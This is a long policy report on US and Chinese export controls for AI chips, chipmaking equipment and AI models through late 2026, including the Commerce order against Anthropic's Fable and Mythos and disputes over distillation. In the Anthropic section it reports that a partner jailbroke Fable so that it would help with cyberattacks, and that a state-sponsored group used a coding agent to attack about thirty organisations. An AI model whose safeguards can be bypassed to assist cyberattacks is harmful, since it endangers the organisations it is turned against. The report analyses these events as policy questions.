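BIS acted first on memory sold separately. Chinese firms such as Huawei could design their own AI processors but depended on foreign suppliers, chiefly in South Korea, for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those processors need. In December 2024 the bureau imposed a licence requirement on HBM that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, a limit that covered all the HBM then in production. The rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing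 Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

The memory rule did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could still send China 96 gigabytes of it inside every H20.

The Trump administration closed that gap in April 2025 with a letter telling Nvidia to obtain a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, after lobbying by Huang, the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. The chips were on sale again, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying them.

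Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and faster memory. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of such chips.

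| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X comes within half a per cent of the TPP limit, so BIS seems to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. The B200, which is from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, remains under a presumption of denial.

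BIS also requires that a chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so that Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit just inside the limits, as it did with the H20. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The buyer must screen its own customers and stop unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network.

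The concession applies only to exports from the United States to users in China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company might therefore get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Kuala Lumpur, where American officials could inspect them more easily. BIS probably feared diversion through third countries, though the policy does nothing to keep the chips out of China itself.

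Allowing H200 sales to China was on paper the largest relaxation since the controls began, as an H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, but few were sold. Nvidia said the licences granted in May 2026 had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

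### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip abroad. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the controls therefore did not stop foreign data centres from serving customers who could not have received the chips themselves.

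The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the chip according to what the data centre will do with it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by failing to ask. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

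Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. It takes 334 B200s to exceed that threshold, or 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, which is about 95 of the eight-chip servers in which Nvidia usually sells them. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. A company could still rent enough computing power to run a modest service or train a small model, but not enough in one place to repeat DeepSeek's training run at the same speed.

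Operators cannot avoid the threshold merely by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility, but it does not do so for unconnected centres. A Chinese developer could presumably rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, although it would struggle to train one large model across them. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and say the industry should comment on the threshold and the counting method. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

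The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence to begin supplying significant compute to a Chinese company. Operators that were doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chips built into foreign-made servers are also covered, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

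BIS reviews these applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, so Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep using foreign data centres for that purpose. But the same chips can train language models, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customers are running.

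A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt but must still meet a reporting condition, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the country licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption does not cover the worldwide rule on Chinese customers, so Microsoft would still need a licence to provide a Chinese company with significant compute there.

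The rule replaces a much broader one, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The Diffusion Rule would have placed almost every country in one of several tiers and limited how many chips most of them could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repeals most of it. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts still applied during the 18 months in between.

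The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tightened the checks on foundries. In 2024 investigators found that circuits another company had ordered from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had ended up in AI processors from Huawei, which was on the Entity List. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires a foundry to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a restricted AI chip unless it has specific grounds to conclude otherwise. These can include BIS's approval of the chip's designer, or a trusted packaging firm's confirmation that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion).

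The November rule removes some of these options when the designer, or its parent company, is in one of the countries, including the five new ones, whose imports of advanced chips now require a licence. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to have an advanced chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip has nothing to do with China. The rule is meant to stop a Chinese company from setting up a design firm in a nearby country and ordering chips through it.

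The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The official text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term.

Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of data centres that served Chinese companies before November. Those operators could rely on BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. What happens to them will affect how much companies trust BIS's written advice.

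### Why equipment controls need the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 BIS required licences for chipmaking equipment going to Chinese plants above a certain level of technology. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the 14- and 16-nanometre generation. (These names no longer correspond to the size of any part.) BIS set similar limits for the two main kinds of memory. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping such plants without a licence, whatever equipment the plants used.

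A Dutch engineer could still install a Dutch machine there, provided it had little American content. This gap was serious because so few companies make lithography equipment. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it send one to China. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the most advanced DUV machines. A foundry can split a pattern over several DUV exposures to print finer detail than one exposure allows. The method is slow and wastes more chips, but SMIC used it to make an advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, so withholding EUV machines alone was not enough to keep China from making advanced chips.

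Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer DUV machines that September. The Dutch list left out two older models that Chinese foundries could also use to make advanced chips. In October, BIS claimed authority over those two models, requiring ASML to get an American licence for any machine that contained any American parts and was going to an advanced Chinese plant. The Dutch government took over licensing of both models from BIS in September 2024.

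The equipment part of the December 2024 rule extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines made anywhere in the world, but exempted machines from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls. The exemption gave allies a reason to write their own rules, because their machines could otherwise fall under American jurisdiction.

Washington might try to restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese machines without those governments' consent, on the grounds that the machines contain American parts. ASML, for example, makes some of its light sources in California. But Dutch and Japanese officials have the customs records, and their courts have authority over the companies. Given time, the companies could also replace the American parts, and a government that resented American pressure might help them.

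Maintenance is harder to control than sales. China has been buying DUV machines for years, and a ban on new ones doesn't stop the installed ones from working. These machines need spare parts and regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers, most of whom are neither American nor employed by American companies. Cutting off that support would do more immediate damage to Chinese production than blocking the next delivery, but the US government cannot easily cut it off unless the Dutch and Japanese governments agree.

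### The three bills before Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released separate drafts of the annual defence bill, both containing identical text from the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). None of these proposals had become law by 9 December, but a vote was possible that week.

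The AI Overwatch Act would bar Commerce from licensing sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies, or to those in other countries of concern. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the ban would cover chips of Blackwell calibre and last at least 18 months. BIS already applies a presumption of denial to such chips, so the immediate effect would be small, but a president could no longer approve their sale as part of a trade deal, as Trump did with less powerful chips in 2025. Because the H200 belongs to an older generation, a ban at the Blackwell level would leave the January 2026 policy in place.

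To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to start requiring proof, such as audits or location checks, that chips sold abroad have stayed where they were supposed to be. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a server in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip sold to a buyer in Singapore was still in the region, but not which building it was in.

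The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to none in March. The Senate version would have made location tracking compulsory and required exporters to report diversion or tampering. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, objected in September that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology would do harm. The objection has some merit, since foreign customers have reason to be wary of equipment that reports to Washington. The December text partly addresses it by offering the option of an audit.

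The MATCH Act would change the most of the three. It would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. The act would also address the gap in controls on maintenance by requiring a licence to service equipment in Chinese chip factories. Factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies would be exempt, and the provisions would expire after five years.

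The Dutch government has fought the bill harder than any other government. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue and that the bill could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML, which has an obvious interest in saying so, told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

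Supporters of the bill can answer that consultation has been under way since 2022 and Chinese foundries are still buying DUV machines. The Dutch can reply that they have tightened their rules repeatedly since then, and that a government facing a 150-day deadline may put less effort into enforcing rules it was told to adopt.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The politics are less favourable to Nvidia this time because of the investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American prosecutors suspect of helping to smuggle Nvidia's chips to China. Sjoerdsma arrived in Washington on 9 December to argue for removing the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said that the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, but it appeared in both drafts, which made a delay less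 likely.

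## How are AI models themselves being restricted?

Export controls on chips apply to physical goods that have to be manufactured and shipped. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. If each weight takes up 8 bits, a model with 70 billion weights can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in less than ten minutes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 8 bits per weight, sending it over the same connection would take about six hours.

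Anyone who receives a copy of a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3's weights, stored in the same way, would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Chip controls therefore limit what a country can do with a copied model, but no government can get the copy back. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the Select Committee on China, pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside other products. Those versions are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

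Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and host the models on servers they control. Customers send prompts and receive answers through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other software, so only text crosses the border. The developer can cut off a customer at any time, which a chip exporter can't do after delivery, but the developer often doesn't know who the customer is.

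A government could try to control a model's weights, particular answers such as working code for a cyberattack, or all use of the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates these because the law treats them differently. The US government started by trying to control the weights.

### The Diffusion Rule's limit on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for limiting how many chips each country could import, also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had already published them for anyone to download.

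Few developers could train a model that requires 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and in training it usually achieves less than half of that. At 40 per cent of the maximum, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have needed nearly four years.

The rule did not affect people who only used a hosted model, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers. The rule's weakness was its reliance on training compute, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers learn to get more from each operation, and a model trained partly on a stronger model's answers can be more capable than its own training compute suggests.

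The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". For about a year, the US government had no working control aimed specifically at AI models.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick, about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 (for the general public) and Mythos 5 (for cybersecurity professionals). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or providing it to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers within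 hours.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. The Trump administration had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales with such a letter in April 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as fairly routine in the chip trade but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

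The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its developer has tried to prevent. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards and could get the model to help with cyberattacks. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

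Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Both sides had an interest in their version, and outsiders could not determine which was right without seeing the demonstration.

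If the worry was that anyone could misuse Fable, a ban on foreigners was an odd response. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order probably covered foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Export law lets the Commerce Department restrict what technology foreigners receive, even inside the United States, where giving them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. It does not let the department stop Americans in the United States from using an American product.

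Anthropic said it could not apply that distinction to its customers at short notice, so Americans lost access as well. The order covered a French engineer in Boston on a temporary visa but not an American colleague in the same office, and an internet address indicates only a user's approximate location, not their citizenship.

The ban on foreign employees could also have made the safety problem worse. Rozenshtein points out that some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards might not have been allowed to work on the model. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). But many of them will have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

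On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners", including the partners' own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic said that the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no exemption for Fable, which had far more users. Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

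Fable returned to the public with new safeguards. A week later, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to give its next model to a small group of partners first. The administration could evidently limit a release without a formal order, at least when the developer was willing.

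The order is well documented. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the first letter, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. It is much less certain whether China had gained access to either model. The letter cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia. Such a risk is enough to justify a licence requirement, but it does not show that anyone in China had used the models. Anthropic's statement described only the jailbreak.

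The evidence of Chinese access to an earlier model is firmer. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. In September 2026 American agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable's output. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot would presumably have collected the material before the order or in the two weeks after it ended. In August, TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* described a further report about models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not evidence of what Commerce knew in June.

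### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce relied on a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require licences where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Both apply to exports, so the order depended on whether typing a question into Fable and reading the reply counts as receiving an export.

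Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS the power to control remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but a vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what a 2018 law means.

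Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. Each answer in which a model explained how to build such a tool would arguably be an export of technology. This argument would support a ban on those answers, or on all foreign use if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. But Commerce's order named the two models and did not depend on any particular kind of answer.

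Commerce could also argue that using a model reveals some of its technology, because a rival can train another model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies by comparing a model to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. With enough effort, an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because BIS wrote an explicit exception for object code and has never written one for hosted models, and training on the answers of a rival's model has become ordinary industrial practice.

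The order's worldwide scope is its weakest point. A regulation about military intelligence in China and Russia might justify stopping users in those countries or users suspected of links to them, but it is a poor basis for requiring a licence for a Canadian law office. On 23 June, a legal technology company with employees in Canada asked a federal court to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to decide.

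BIS avoided the same question in its November rule on foreign data centres by controlling the supply of chips instead of remote access. Nothing comparable is supplied when a hosted model stays on its developer's servers, so a lasting control on foreign use would be safer if a new act of Congress authorised it. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from even this short episode that they could lose access overnight.

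### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, the "student", on the answers of a more capable one, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For each token in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible token, based on the ones before it. If it gave the teacher's token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*. A probability of 1 per cent gives an error of 4.6, and 50 per cent gives 0.7. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

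This saves compute because the teacher's developer has already done the work of training a capable model. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in 100 attempts. To collect 1,000 correct solutions from it, a developer has to generate and check about 100,000 attempts. A teacher that succeeds nine times in ten needs only about 1,100, and those run on its owner's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a team can train on a good answer as often as it likes.

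Distillation can thus partly offset the controls on chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy the newest Nvidia processors can still benefit from the processors used to train and run an American model. However, it needs its own compute to train the student model, which usually learns selected skills rather than all of the teacher's abilities.

Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these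 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then training a smaller model on those plans to organise such work.

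These papers show that well-known Chinese institutions distilled American models. They do not show how much distillation contributed to China's best models, because the published projects were small and several concerned narrow skills. The government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not tell companies to copy American models.

The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. A Chinese company that distils Claude or GPT needs fewer American chips but relies on American models, which their owners can withhold. This dependence is weaker than dependence on chips or machines, because the distilled model keeps the abilities it has gained if the company loses access to the American model. The company can't then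 distil that model's successors, however.

### The American accusations and China's reply

The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, and said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

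The advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. This is hard to accept as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions, but the mistake makes it difficult to tell which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

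The volume of tokens alone is also not enough to confirm or refute the agencies' claim. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But developers use most of those tokens to teach a model language and general knowledge, and use much smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples to teach it to reason or write software. A few billion tokens of expert answers could matter a great deal at that stage.

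A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The second account seems more likely, because distillation explains how one model acquires another's skills but not how DeepSeek trained and ran large models on limited hardware.

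US Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity might amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. By September, Beijing was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

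China's defence is partly sound, because distillation is legal and developers everywhere use it. The Americans object to how the Chinese companies got the answers they trained on. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models, and Anthropic's do the same unless the company gives permission. Breaking those terms is primarily a breach of contract, and the contract is difficult to enforce against a customer in China who used someone else's account.

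*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and for the government to put companies responsible for distillation on the Entity List. By mid-October no company had been listed for distillation, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a response that relied more on technical defences and on procurement bans against Chinese models. Listing would cut a company off from American chips and other goods, but it might not affect the company's use of American models, because it is unclear whether such use is an export. Z.ai was already on the list when, according to the agencies, it distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

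### What American companies have done themselves

American developers can refuse customers without settling that legal question. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China or another country it does not serve. Because this rule depends on ownership rather than location, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also lost access to Claude.

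BIS used almost the same ownership test in the Affiliates Rule later that month, but applied it only to companies owned by firms on US restricted-party lists. Anthropic's ban covers many more Chinese companies, and the US government cannot suspend it in trade negotiations the way it suspended the Affiliates Rule.

The ban depends on Anthropic knowing who its customers are, and it does not seem to have kept Chinese companies out. The American agencies allege that several of them continued to distill Claude after the ban took effect. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba forbade its employees to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, which suggests that some of them had been using it.

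Developers have therefore made distillation itself harder. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation in ways that could expose the model's reasoning. That reasoning is especially valuable for training because it shows how the model reached an answer. Anthropic also separated its models more strictly from one another. The three agencies advise companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they learn, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer who comes under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it.

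There are signs that such defences work. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said they are one reason Z.ai's next flagship model is late. In July, Anthropic also urged the government to tighten export controls, arguing that unauthorised distillation was closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

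### China's controls on its own AI

Beijing has concentrated on keeping companies, people and technical knowledge in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, for $2 billion. China's state planning agency banned the deal on 27 April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under investment review rules from 2021 (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

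Meta had promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Promises that might have reassured an American regulator worried about Chinese influence could only have made matters worse for a Chinese regulator worried about losing the company. Beijing also reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country, as Hürriyet Daily News' *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* notes, and investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad. The Straits Times reports that China has since extended travel restrictions to leading AI specialists at private firms.

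In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. According to people familiar with the talks, officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. They were motivated partly by fear that Washington might use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

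A milder draft followed in October. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, issued with the science ministry), proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Some would be banned from export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives as examples the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Others, such as AI techniques for finding software flaws, would need an export licence.

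Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft therefore does not restrict the activity that Commerce tried to stop in June. It applies when the technology itself moves abroad, for instance when a company licenses a model to a foreign firm to run on that firm's own servers.

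Open-weight models are hard to fit into such a system because publishing the weights transfers the technology to everyone at once. According to ifeng's record of the ministry's answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry would exempt anything already public and grant automatic licences for new open-source releases, which it said would amount to approval on filing. That would keep Chinese models easy to obtain abroad, while giving officials notice of each release and a procedure they could later make stricter.

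Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the catalogue was still a draft when public consultation closed on 15 November. The requirement covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, which would include another deal like Meta's. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases by 22 October, six days after the requirement took effect, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration therefore seems to be little more than a formality for now.

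## How much American computing power do Chinese developers still get, and have the controls slowed them?

The controls on chips have lasted longer than those on models, but Chinese developers still get American computing power in four ways. They use chips they bought before October 2022, buy chips that Washington permits, buy smuggled chips, and rent chips in other countries.

Researchers add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.5. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20, which can run some models faster than an H100.

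### Chips that China bought lawfully

Chips bought before October 2022 are now the smallest of the four sources. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates them at about 198,000 Nvidia A100s and 3,000 comparable AMD chips, together equivalent to about 63,000 H100s. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so the Chinese share is partly guesswork.

Lawful purchases since then totaled about 400,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the year before BIS dropped the connection-speed test, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia had disabled so much of each chip. AMD's counterpart to the H20 added another 22,000.

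ChinaTalk estimates all lawful purchases, before and after October 2022, at 395,000 to 570,000 (90 per cent range). It is more confident in this estimate than in its others because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and designed several chips specifically for China.

The H200 has added little to Chinese developers' computing power so far. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported in the first half of 2026 that Nvidia had licences and orders but had not shipped a single H200 to China. Buyers could not comply with both governments, because US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

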